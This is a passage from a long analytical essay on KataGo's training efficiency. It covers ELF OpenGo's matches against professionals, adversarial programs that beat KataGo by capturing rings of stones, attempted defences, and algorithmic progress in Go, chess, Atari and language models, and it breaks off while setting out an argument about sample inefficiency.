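The gap would be larger if it included the positions searched in each game. If Lee considered 100 positions before each of his moves and made 100 moves a game, he would have considered 500 million positions over 50,000 games. By its millionth game, KataGo had searched about 50 billion, or 100 times as many. The figure of 100 positions is only illustrative, but a person can't examine hundreds of positions a move as quickly as KataGo does in self-play.

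The human figure also understates what Lee learned from, because it leaves out the games he studied without playing and everything that teachers and books told him. Silver and colleagues describe human Go knowledge as the product of millions of games over thousands of years, whereas AlphaGo Zero and KataGo had to discover their strategy from the rules. Lake and colleagues accept that people start with a great deal of prior knowledge, but they see it as part of what a machine would need to learn as quickly. The 20-fold gap is therefore between a program that started from random play and a person who could use what earlier players had learned.

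## Superhuman strength: what the cheaper programs can and cannot do

Superhuman strength here means playing well enough to beat the best professionals in ordinary games, with a stated amount of search. A fall in compute is meaningful only if the later programs reach the same level as the earlier ones, so the evidence for each program's strength matters. ELF OpenGo's April 2018 network beat top professionals directly. AlphaGo Zero and KataGo beat, or were rated above, other programs that had strong records against people. Wu rates KataGo as stronger than any person, though it learned from many more games than any person plays. KataGo still fails a stricter standard, which requires that no opponent can reliably win by provoking mistakes that an ordinary player would avoid.

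### ELF's games against professionals

For the open programs, the best direct evidence of superhuman strength is a set of 20 games that Tian and colleagues arranged, in which ELF's April network beat four professionals every time. Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, played five games each. They received a fee, with a significant bonus for winning. ELF took up to 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 playouts, while the professionals had no time limit. Most games lasted three to four hours, and the longest took more than six.

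ELF's 20 straight wins do not establish how large its advantage is. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* calculates that they imply, with 95% confidence, a winning chance of at least 83% against players like those ELF beat. A program that wins 99% of its games would usually win 20 in a row too.

ELF also made mistakes in these games. Its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as misreading ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at those moments but couldn't hold it to the end.

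The researchers rate the network that Facebook released later about 150 Elo points above the April one, and they hypothesise that it is also superhuman.

### Strength depends on search

ELF searched 80,000 playouts a move against the professionals, 50 times the 1,600 that Wu used to compare most of the programs. Even doubling the search gave one side a gain of about 200 Elo points in tests by Tian and colleagues. With doubled search, White won 80% to 90% of games, but Black won only 55% to 75%, and Black's benefit had almost disappeared at 25,600 playouts, the top of the tested range.

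A single network can play at very different levels depending on how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that, without search, KataGo's June 2022 network plays like a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,740 on a public list of professional players. With eight playouts a move it would be among the world's top 500, and with 512 it would reach about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human.

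Wu inferred the strength of the 2019 network from its games against ELF and Leela Zero. The steps behind the 2022 estimate also give a rating for that earlier network:

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Best human player in 2022 | 3,845 |
| ELF's April 2018 network, 80,000 playouts, assuming it beats that player in at least 90% of games | at least 4,245 |
| ELF's released network, 80,000 playouts | at least 4,395 |
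| KataGo's 2019 network, 80,000 playouts, treated as equal to ELF | at least 4,395 |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 1,600 playouts (calculated) | about 3,560 |

The last figure is almost 300 points below the best human, but it isn't a firm estimate. ELF's 20–0 record is also consistent with a lead of 800 points over the best player instead of 400, which would put KataGo with 1,600 playouts about 100 points above that player. The deduction for the shorter search may also be too large, because it comes from games between KataGo networks. Still, ELF's matches don't establish that KataGo was superhuman at 1,600 playouts, the setting Wu's label applies to.

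The case for superhuman strength is much stronger at 80,000 playouts. Even KataGo's best 15-block network, from 2.5 million games into the run, would have a rating of about 4,070. A single V100 can run that many playouts in less than a minute. The fifty-fold reduction in compute doesn't depend on this, since it compares KataGo and ELF at equal search.

### Why ratings can mislead

If a project rates each version of its network only by games against the previous version, the rating rises whenever the new version wins, even if the program has become worse against older versions. More frequent comparisons inflate the scale further. In ELF's training, Tian and colleagues saw that a rating based on games among all the saved versions showed the network getting weaker between steps 300,000 and 400,000, but the rating based on consecutive versions did not show the decline.

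Wu's comparison with other programs avoids this problem, but KataGo, ELF and Leela Zero all learned by self-play with similar networks. If they share a weakness, games among them will rarely reveal it.

Estimating a program's strength through a long chain of comparisons adds errors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates the human-scale rating of a version of AlphaZero using 800 playouts a move, starting from two older programs with known amateur ranks. The chain through GNU Go gave AlphaZero a rating of 3,174, roughly 300th in the world. The chain through Pachi gave 3,813, close to the best human player. The two ratings differ by 639 points, so at least one is wrong by hundreds of points.

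### Ladders

A program can beat professionals and still misplay ladders, which beginners learn. Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder positions and tested ELF's successive networks on them. The networks generally improved while the learning rate stayed constant, got worse after each reduction in the rate, and then recovered, but they still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts usually helped but didn't remove the mistakes.

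A beginner needs only a few examples to grasp how ladders work. The researchers suspect that ELF's network memorised particular ladders instead, because its filters are poorly suited to them.

KataGo's ladder inputs remedy the problem with little compute, but Wu could add them only because he knew about it. The same method can't fix a weakness that no one has noticed.

### A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

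In 2022, researchers at MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, the research organisation FAR AI and other institutions looked for such weaknesses by training programs solely to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes these programs, which had to follow the rules of Go. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The attacker used a small six-block network, started with random weights and searched 600 playouts a move. Its training differed from ordinary self-play in three ways:

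1. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
2. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it drew the reply from KataGo's policy. This predicts the reply of a KataGo that doesn't search, which is much cheaper than running KataGo's full search each time.
3. It began against early, weak KataGo networks and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning. Near the end, the researchers raised KataGo's search step by step to 131,072 playouts a move.

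The first attacker, which took about 20 GPU-days to train, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's June 2022 network when that network played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. At its last move, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by about 86 once both sides had passed. Human players would count the attacker's scattered stones as dead, but the computer rules used in the match leave them on the board. KataGo had trained on these rules, so passing early was a real error, though an easy one to fix. The attack failed once KataGo searched 32 playouts, and a rule against passing early stopped it completely.

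The researchers then trained a second attacker against KataGo with that rule, and this one found a much more serious weakness. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. Then it surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it loses the ring.

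| KataGo's playouts a move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These figures are for KataGo without the passing rule, so the attack doesn't depend on that rule. Ten million playouts take more than an hour a move on a fast home computer. Search normally corrects a bad evaluation by finding the moves that refute it. Here the network probably rates the ring as safe in almost every continuation, so the search rarely examines its capture until that is only a few moves away.

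The attacker isn't a good Go player. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no single rating scale can describe all four results.

Training the second attacker took about 2,220 GPU-days. The researchers put this at 14% of the compute used to train the June 2022 KataGo network, based on a deliberately low estimate of 15,881 GPU-days. A later estimate of 21,681 GPU-days lowers the share to 10%. The attack still used more than four times the 513 GPU-days of KataGo's whole 2019 run. An earlier version of the attacker, trained for about 750 GPU-days, won 65% of its games against KataGo with the passing rule and 4,096 playouts.

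### People can repeat the attack

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 playouts a move.

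Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI and FineArt, a program by the Chinese company Tencent. The attacking program itself, which had trained only against KataGo, won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero and five of 142 against ELF's released network with 80,000 playouts, the amount of search ELF had used to beat the professionals. These win rates are low, but the attacker was predicting KataGo's replies while playing a different program.

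ELF and Leela Zero have the same weakness, although ELF used about fifty times as much computation as KataGo. The weakness is therefore not a side effect of the shortcuts that reduced KataGo's computation.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an attacker was building such a ring. They later added more positions and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against KataGo searching only 32 playouts a move.

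This protected KataGo only against that version of the attacker. After about 1,150 more GPU-days of training, the attacker could beat KataGo again, winning 47% of its games at 4,096 playouts with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers.

The first defence tested was KataGo's own, which trained the network on more examples of the weakness. One attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 playouts with another variant of the ring. A second attacker won 91% of games at 512 playouts with a different trick. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating an earlier board then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The network even has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. KataGo's developers added positions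 from both attacks to its training, but a new attacker still beat the May 2024 network. That attacker started from the May 2023 attacker and needed only about 290 more GPU-days of training, less than 1% of KataGo's total.

Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker at 256 playouts. The defensive training took 282 GPU-days in total, while the attack training took 5,114. Still, the last attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 playouts and 42% at 65,536.

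The researchers also trained two attackers that had never played against the intermediate versions. These won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 playouts, but only about 5% at 4,096, so the defence made KataGo harder to beat when it searched longer. The defence also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original June 2022 network beat the defended one in 66% of games, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

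Wu had suggested that the filters in KataGo's network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. To check this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 playouts a move, and it won two of three games against professionals. A new attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 playouts, again by capturing a ring, so the filters alone can't explain the weakness. The original attacker, without any further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 playouts.

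| Network | Training compute, GPU-days | Playouts a move | Best ring attacker's wins | Attacker's total compute, relative to the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 21,681 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
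| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 28,296, including the attackers | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 563 | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

More training did not remove the weakness. The June 2022 network had used about 42 times as much compute as the 2019 run, or 31 times by the lower estimate, and it lost almost every game. The May 2024 network had used about 81 times as much and had also trained on examples of the attack for well over a year, but it still lost most of its games. The vision transformer, which took about as much compute to train as KataGo did in 2019, failed in the same way.

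The lower win rates since 2022 suggest that the defences helped. Each row has a different attacker, and some trained for longer or found a better variant, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo became weaker after May 2023.

### Shallow understanding or rare mistakes?

One could take these results as evidence that KataGo never understood Go. A person who learns to capture the group inside the ring can answer every variant of the attack, because they are all the same problem to a person, whereas KataGo has to learn each variant separately. Tseng and colleagues report that differences in the size or shape of the inner group, which hardly matter to a human player, were enough to defeat a defence that had worked against earlier attackers. ELF's trouble with ladders looks similar, because the network handles many examples correctly without having learned the rule that covers them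 all.

KataGo's defenders can reply that every player has blind spots and that this one almost never matters. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers who found the weakness knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting it. Finding it took about a million games against a fixed copy of the program. KataGo remains far stronger than any person against opponents who play normal Go.

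The mistake is rare in ordinary games, but it matters much more once an opponent knows of it. A strong human player can now produce the losing position almost at will, and the program will keep making the mistake until someone retrains it. Human professionals have weaknesses too, but a professional who lost a large group this way would be unlikely to lose the next ten games in the same way.

The gap in the programs' understanding is more likely to come from self-play than from limited training compute, because programs trained with far more compute have the same gap. A program that plays only against itself sees only the positions that its own style produces. If neither side sets up the ring, neither side loses by misjudging it, and the network gets no signal that its evaluation is wrong. More games of the same kind can make the program stronger elsewhere without correcting this error.

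Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attackers, or replacing ordinary self-play with methods that maintain many different strategies. They call a program "human-robust" if there is no point in its games at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, consistently get a substantially better result. None of the programs they tested met this standard, since an amateur could avoid the losing move virtually every time. KataGo reduced the compute needed for ordinary playing strength fifty-fold, but how much a human-robust Go program would need is still unknown.

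## Algorithmic progress: how far it continued and whether it carries over

DeepMind published the AlphaZero method in December 2017, and by June 2019 KataGo had matched ELF's version of it with about one fiftieth of the computation. The computation needed therefore halved about every three months, on average, over those 18 months. At that pace, training a program of ELF's strength would have taken about 10 GPU-days by the end of 2020. KataGo's next run took more than 300 GPU-days, so most of the fifty-fold reduction was a one-off gain, and progress continued much more slowly after it.

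In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says early progress was fast because DeepMind had deliberately kept AlphaZero plain, to show how well the basic method worked without refinements. This left "low-hanging fruit that had specifically been left unpicked", so the gains were available only once. New ideas in a field usually fail, but right after AlphaZero many of them worked, and people working on Leela Chess Zero found the same.

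### The 2020 run

KataGo's third major run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020 and included 157 days of training. According to KataGo's training history, it passed the final network of the earlier 2019 run in 12 to 14 days, instead of 19. It used 28 GPUs during that time, or 336 to 392 GPU-days, compared with about 505 for the whole 2019 run, a reduction of 1.3x to 1.5x. Wu estimates a slightly larger reduction of 1.5x to 2x.

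The timing of the comparison may explain the difference. A self-play program gains a lot of strength when its developers lower the learning rate at the end of a run, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller. In the 2020 run, the 40-block network gained 3 Elo points between day 117 and day 145, then 229 in the last 12 days, after Wu had cut the learning rate to a seventh in two steps. The 2019 network came from the end of its run, while the 2020 network that overtook it came from before these late gains. If the 2019 network had already benefited from a lower rate, the date when the new run overtook it understates the improvement.

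Wu had found one of the improvements between the two runs. In his Jane Street post on the 2019 run, he describes giving more weight in training to positions where the search disagreed strongly with the policy. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

surprise = Σ π(a) log (π(a) / p(a))

where π(a) is the search's share of playouts for move a and p(a) is the policy's probability for it. Suppose the search gives a move 80% of its playouts. If the policy had given that move 75%, the surprise is only about 0.007, counting all other moves as one. If the policy had given it 5%, the surprise is about 1.9. The network has much more to learn from the position where it was badly wrong, so training draws it more often. Wu called the effect a mild improvement.

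### Whether the data needs fell too

Each KataGo network's name contains the number of training samples that the run had recorded by then and the number of positions that the network had drawn from them in training. The ratings below come from a common pool of test games at 1,200 playouts a move:

| | 2019 run | 2020 run |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10-block network in self-play: samples (rating) | 55 million (−476) | 67 million (−280) |
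| Last 15-block network in self-play: samples (rating) | 140 million (327) | 150 million (512) |
| 20-block network: samples (rating) | 242 million (908), day 19 | 222 million (959), day 15.5 |
| Positions drawn in training up to that 20-block network, all sizes (calculated) | 0.95 billion | 1.54 billion |

The 2020 run was 51 Elo points stronger with 8% fewer samples. It had overtaken the 2019 network a few days earlier, and if it recorded samples at a steady rate, it had about 190 to 210 million by then. That is 14% to 21% fewer than the 2019 run needed, a smaller reduction than in computation. The networks' names don't include the number of games, so the reduction in games could be slightly different.

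Part of this saving came from training more on the same data. The 2020 run drew each sample about seven times on average, compared with about four in 2019. Reusing samples this way gets more from each game for little extra compute, as long as the network doesn't start to memorise the results.

### Falling cost and rising spending

The 2020 run did not stop when it had overtaken its predecessor. Wu raised the number of GPUs to 36 on day 14 and to 46 on day 38, and he moved to networks with 30 and 40 blocks:

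| Day of the 2020 run | GPU-days so far (calculated) | Best network's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 210 | 512 |
| 15.5 | 446 | 959 |
| 38.5 | 1,279 | 1,293 |
| 117 | 4,890 | 1,687 |
| 157 | 6,730 | 1,919 |

The full run used about 13 times as much computation as the 2019 run, but it needed a third to a half less to reach the 2019 level. Wu used the rest to train the program beyond that level.

Between days 15 and 117, each doubling of computation added about 210 Elo points. This measure is generous because both sides had the same number of playouts in the test games, which favours large, slow networks. At equal network size, the final 20-block network of 2020 was 737 Elo points above the final 20-block network of 2019.

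The extra training computation also reduced the computation needed for strong play. Wu kept training some of the smaller networks on games that the larger ones had played. One 15-block network trained this way reached a rating of 935, above the 908 of the best 20-block network from 2019, and it needs less than half as much computation per evaluation. Producing it did not take less computation, because it learned from a run with 466 million samples, almost twice as many as the 2019 run recorded in total. But anyone who downloads the network can use it without generating those samples.

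The run used no outside data for the first 117 days. In the last 40 days Wu tried limited amounts of it, with mixed results, so the gains in that period are not evidence of how much human games can add.

### The volunteer run up to November 2026

Since November 2020, volunteers have continued the training, starting from the third run's networks. According to KataGo's *About This Run*, 1,520 people had contributed 106.3 million games by 16 November 2026. This is 25 times as many games as the 2019 run, but fewer than the 140 million that Yamashita's comparison gives for AlphaZero's second Go run. In the week before that date, only 62 people contributed, producing about 408,000 games, and one of them produced 38% of those. At that rate, the project generates as many games as the 2019 run in about ten weeks.

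Computation rose even more than the number of games. Tseng and colleagues' estimate of the computation used for the May 2024 network was already about 80 times the figure for the 2019 run.

These totals can't show how much compute it would now take to train a program of a given strength, because the volunteers started from a network that was already very strong. Measuring that would require a new run from random play with current methods, and the 2024 version of KataGo's training history lists no such run after 2020. The remaining evidence covers separate improvements, mostly measured in Elo points.

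Some of KataGo's improvements changed the search and left the network unchanged. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, Wu, writing as lightvector, estimated that the search improvements in that version added "something like 75ish Elo". A later version recognises when different orders of moves lead to the same position and searches that position only once. According to KataGo's *Releases*, this graph search adds between 0 and nearly 100 Elo, depending on the hardware and the length of the search. The volunteer project estimates that doubling a network's speed adds 150 to 250 Elo, so a gain of 75 Elo is equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.2x to 1.4x, and 100 Elo to at most about 1.6x. These gains reduce the computation needed to play well. They also help training if self-play uses the same search, but nobody has published how much.

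Other improvements changed the network. In January 2023 KataGo released an 18-block network that used a new kind of block. It was about as strong as the older 60-block networks and faster to run. A 28-block version followed in May 2024. It was slower than the 18-block network, but users' tests indicated that it was stronger even with equal thinking time.

The largest design change came in 2026, when KataGo moved from convolutional networks to transformers, which Tseng and colleagues had tried. The first official version to support them appeared in July, and the project began using them for self-play in late August. KataGo's developers call them stronger and more efficient than all earlier models but give no figures. In September they added that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems they were trying to fix. AI Sensei, a company that sells game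 analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, but it also gives no measurements.

A new optimizer, the procedure that turns prediction errors into adjustments of the weights, may have reduced the number of games needed for training. In March 2026 a contributor released a strong 28-block network that he had trained with a new optimizer, apparently Muon, judging by the network's name. He trained it mostly on games the project had already published. For language models, Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?* cites a 2025 result that Muon gives the same performance as a standard optimizer with about half the computation. That saving doesn't carry over directly to Go, because playing the games takes nearly all the computation, and halving the computation used to adjust the weights would save little. To save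 more, the optimizer would have to produce a better network from the same games. The March network is a sign that this may be possible, but the project has published no comparison that isolates the optimizer's effect.

### Superhuman play from one graphics card

Reaching superhuman strength takes less compute than matching ELF. In KataGo's 2020 readme, the developers estimate that about 28 GPUs reached superhuman level in "perhaps just three to six days", or 84 to 168 GPU-days. In the January 2021 readme, they estimate that one top-end consumer card could possibly do it "within a few months" if the run were well tuned. The two estimates are consistent, since 84 to 168 GPU-days is about three to five and a half months on a single card as fast as a V100. The developers also expect a few strong GPUs to produce a high-ranking amateur player within days.

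ELF had probably become superhuman by the end of its first nine days of training, which used about 49 GPU-years. KataGo's 2020 methods needed 100 to 200 times less computation to reach that level. The range is loose because neither team tested exactly when its network passed the best humans, and because whether a program counts as superhuman depends on how much search it may use in a match. A ratio larger than 50 is plausible here because KataGo's lead over earlier programs had always been greatest at lower levels of play.

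In 2017, Pascutto calculated that repeating DeepMind's longer run would take 1,700 years on his graphics card. That run continued far past the level of the best human players, so the figure is not directly comparable with "a few months".

### Other programs with KataGo's methods

At least two other developers have built programs on Wu's published methods, which suggests that KataGo's gains did not depend on his particular code or on luck with one run.

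The readme for Sayuri, an independent Go program, describes its learning efficiency as "apparently better" than that of KataGo's June 2019 run. In the training log, the developer reports that Sayuri drew level with Leela Zero's network 127 after the equivalent of about 0.99 billion evaluations of a b20×c256 network, winning 293 games and losing 303 with 400 playouts a move on each side. KataGo's February 2019 run used about 30 billion evaluations to come close to Leela Zero's network 130, and the June run was two and a half to three times as efficient as the February run.

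At face value, Sayuri needed about a tenth of the computation that KataGo's June run used to reach this level. That is hard to reconcile with KataGo's own improvement of 1.5x to 2x in the following year. Sayuri played the match with newer search methods that Leela Zero lacked, so Sayuri's network may have been weaker than the result implies. The count of evaluations also comes from Sayuri's developer, and the comparison covers only one level of play, well below ELF's. The result suggests that efficiency kept improving after 2020, but it is a weak basis for estimating by how much.

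The developer of p3achygo, another independent program, combined KataGo's techniques with Gumbel search, which Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. Gumbel search addresses a weakness of the standard search when there are few playouts. Suppose three moves have policy probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and only the third wins. With two playouts, the standard search tries the first move and then either the first again or the second. It never tries the third, so the training target contains no information about the winning move.

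Gumbel search begins by drawing a fixed number of different moves at random, in proportion to the policy. If it draws two of the three, the winning move is among them about 27% of the time:

10% (drawn first) + 50% × 10/50 (after the first move) + 40% × 10/60 (after the second) ≈ 27%

The search then estimates the value of each sampled move, and the training target raises the probability of high-value moves, regardless of how many playouts they received. If the value estimates are correct, the new target is guaranteed to be at least as good as the old policy on average, even after very few playouts, whereas the standard search has no such guarantee.

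With Gumbel search, p3achygo started at 64 playouts a move and rose gradually to 448, where other programs use from several hundred to a few thousand. Its developer reports no measurement of how much compute this saved. He found playout cap randomization the most striking of Wu's ideas. It let him train on each sample slightly more than four times with little overfitting, almost the same number as KataGo in 2019. He also started some games from positions in earlier games, as Go-Exploit does, but did not measure the effect.

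KLENT's results on a 9×9 board are better evidence that a program can learn well with less search, but games on the full board are much longer.

### Unusual positions needed separate training

Wu also tested whether a strong network's skill extends to a position far from ordinary play. He chose problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed in Go. It involves races between huge groups in which a single liberty decides the outcome. One large group can be captured in one move, but capturing it too early loses. The June 2019 network missed many of the key moves, as did every other program Wu knew of.

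Wu continued training that network for a week on 28 GPUs. About 70% of the games started from the problem, most of them partway through known variations, and the rest were ordinary games. He used human solutions only for starting positions, without labeling the moves people considered best. According to his Jane Street post, the network found most of the surprising moves that people had discovered, along with three new ones in the main line. The best human line gave Black a win by three points, but KataGo's evaluation was that White wins by one or two.

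The week took about 196 GPU-days, two fifths of what the whole 2019 run had used to learn Go from scratch. KataGo's efficiency gains carried over to this problem because it learned with the same methods, but its knowledge from ordinary games did not. That knowledge carried over better to small boards, but still not fully. Wu tells Go Magic that his general network judged 9×9 openings too erratically for an opening book, so he trained a copy for a few more months on that board alone. Many of the copy's evaluations are still around a 70% chance of winning, although with perfect play every position is a certain win, loss or draw.

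### Chess on a budget of $43

Braun's 2026 chess study is the closest test of whether the methods work outside Go. Braun trained a network from random play in two and a half days for $43.20, on one rented machine with eight RTX 4070 SUPER gaming cards. He then played it against Stockfish 13, a leading conventional chess program, with fixed limits on Stockfish's search. With 100,000 playouts a move, which were estimated to take under five seconds, the network reached 3,251 on a rating scale based on published tests of Stockfish. Without search it reached 1,658.

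The rating scale isn't calibrated against games with people, so these figures don't establish superhuman strength by themselves. The program was about 400 points below the upper end of Stockfish 13's range. The price covers only the final run, not the several earlier campaigns and dozens of experiments used to find the settings.

The run needed about as much play as KataGo's did in 2019:

| | Chess run | KataGo, 2019 run |
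|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.25 million | 4.2 million |
| Recorded positions | 209 million | 241 million |
| Playouts (estimated) | 0.1 trillion | 0.35 trillion |
| Positions drawn in training | 0.84 billion | 0.95 billion |

The programs' strengths can't be compared across different games, but both programs still needed millions of training games. The table therefore gives no evidence that methods for reducing training compute also let programs learn from a few thousand games.

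Braun kept most of KataGo's ideas in some form, though he rarely measured their effect on playing strength one by one:

| Method in KataGo | What happened in chess |
|---|---|
| Full searches on a quarter of the moves | Dropped |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | Kept, without a separate test |
| Global pooling | Kept; it seemed to speed up learning |
| Predicting the search result for the next move | Kept, without a long test |
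| Extra draws for surprising positions | Kept, for 70% of the draws |
| A growing window of training data | Kept, from 0.6 to 20 million positions |
| Starting with a small network | Kept for the step from small to medium |
| Switching networks when prediction errors match | Replaced by matches |
| Graph search | Dropped |

Comparing prediction errors was the idea that failed most clearly. It led the system to promote a larger network that was about 270 Elo points weaker than the one it replaced. The larger network had lower errors partly because it had trained longer on the same stored games. Braun then required a new network to score at least 48% in two matches in a row.

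Playout cap randomization had a practical drawback besides the lost move targets. A graphics card is efficient only when it evaluates many positions together. In one test, once the short searches had finished, the remaining long ones filled only 86 of the 320 places in a batch. Filling the rest meant running several playouts of the same search at once, which makes each search slightly worse.

How much graph search helps also depends on the game. In chess, two identical-looking boards can differ in castling rights, in how often the position has occurred or in the count towards a draw, so a program can't always treat them as one position. In Braun's test, sharing exact repeats saved less than 0.2% of network evaluations and made the search more than 8% slower. The network was untrained, which may have reduced the number of repeats, but in a separate count during more realistic self-play, only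 about 4% of evaluations were repeats at 800 playouts a move.

Searching less in decided positions weakened an early version of the chess program. Under a rule similar to KataGo's rule for lost games, the program left long endgames out of the main training data and searched them only briefly. As a result, the network didn't learn to finish won endgames, and 27% to 32% of games reached the move limit without a result. The program then labelled those games with estimates from its shallow searches, which made the next network worse. Saving search this way is much less risky in Go, because the board fills up and the game ends by itself.

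Braun also tried to improve on fixed search lengths. One version predicted which positions needed more search and moved playouts to them. This improved the agreement between its move targets and those of very long searches about as much as making every search 18% longer, but the resulting networks were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than those from fixed searches. Another version stopped searches that no longer seemed useful. It skipped 14% of the playouts, but the training cycle became only 3% faster because the program was already playing games while it trained. Counting evaluations, as Wu did, can therefore overstate how much time or money a method saves.

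Some of the reduction in computing time came from running the network faster, not from changes to learning. Better software raised the network's speed by a factor of 1.86 in one test, and 8-bit arithmetic added a further factor of 1.31 in a different test. The 8-bit arithmetic required a redesigned network, because rounding the numbers in an ordinary network changed most of its preferred moves.

Extra search also adds less playing strength in chess than in Go. In Braun's chess tests, doubling the playouts added about 81 Elo points in the range he measured best, well below the 150 to 250 that KataGo's developers expect from doubling the speed in Go. A method that halves the computation therefore adds fewer Elo points in chess.

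The move to transformers seems to have carried over between the games, with chess ahead of Go. Leela Chess Zero had replaced its convolutional networks with transformers by 2024. In the forum thread *Lc0 Blog Post*, opened by smatovic, one reader put the gain from an older network to a new transformer at 270 Elo points. The figure doesn't account for differences in the compute used to train or run the two networks.

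### Atari, where the saving is in samples

KataGo greatly reduced the computation needed but only slightly reduced the number of games, whereas research on Atari video games has produced the opposite result. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, which learned each of 26 games from 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play. Its average score was 194% of the human testers' score, and its median was 109%. DQN, an earlier program from DeepMind, had needed about 500 times as much play for comparable results.

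EfficientZero is based on MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero has to learn how its environment responds to actions, so it trains a network to predict the consequences of each action and runs its tree search on those predictions. A playout therefore uses computation but no game time. EfficientZero also trains the network so that its predicted internal description of the next screen matches the description it computes from the actual next screen. This gives a correction at every step, even when the score doesn't change, much as ownership targets give KataGo 361 corrections at the end of a game.

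A follow-up, EfficientZero V2 (2024), extended the method to simulated robot control and outperformed DreamerV3, a strong general method, in 50 of 66 tasks. These results show that self-taught programs can learn from far less experience when researchers make that the goal and use more computation to achieve it. They don't establish how many games a Go program would need. A Go program already has exact rules, so a learned model would not reduce the amount of play it needs any more than extra search could.

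### Rates in other fields

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI measured how much the computation needed to reach a fixed result had fallen. For image recognition at the level of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, they found a 44-fold reduction over seven years, or a halving every 16 months. They also estimated that AlphaZero, a year after AlphaGo Zero, needed an eighth of the computation to reach the same level.

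The eightfold gain for Go is much less certain than the figure for images, because the published details of AlphaZero's Go training leave its computation uncertain by a factor of about nine. Multiplying this gain by KataGo's fiftyfold gain would combine comparisons with different starting points and levels of play.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8x reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. KataGo's improvement of 1.5x to 2x from June 2019 to June 2020 is near or below the bottom of that range. But the KataGo figure is one measurement of one program, and most of the improvement came from one developer with a few dozen GPUs, whereas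 the language-model estimate averages over a large research field.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a single rate of algorithmic progress describes language models. Earlier estimates implied a total gain of about 22,000x from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of removing innovations from small models and combined the results with published estimates for other innovations, but could explain less than 100x. They attribute most of the rest to changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, above all the move from older recurrent networks to transformers. Wu's ablations left a similar but smaller gap, and he too suspected that some of his methods became more valuable later in training.

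## The argument from sample inefficiency, premise by premise

The large amounts of experience that programs like AlphaGo Zero needed have become part of a wider argument for not expecting dangerous AI from deep learning. It combines claims that different writers have made separately:

1. The first systems to do well at hard tasks needed far more experience than people do.
2. This need belongs to deep learning itself, not only to its first versions.
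3. Most tasks that matter offer no cheap supply of experience.
4. Without such a supply, these systems will not reach dangerous general competence.

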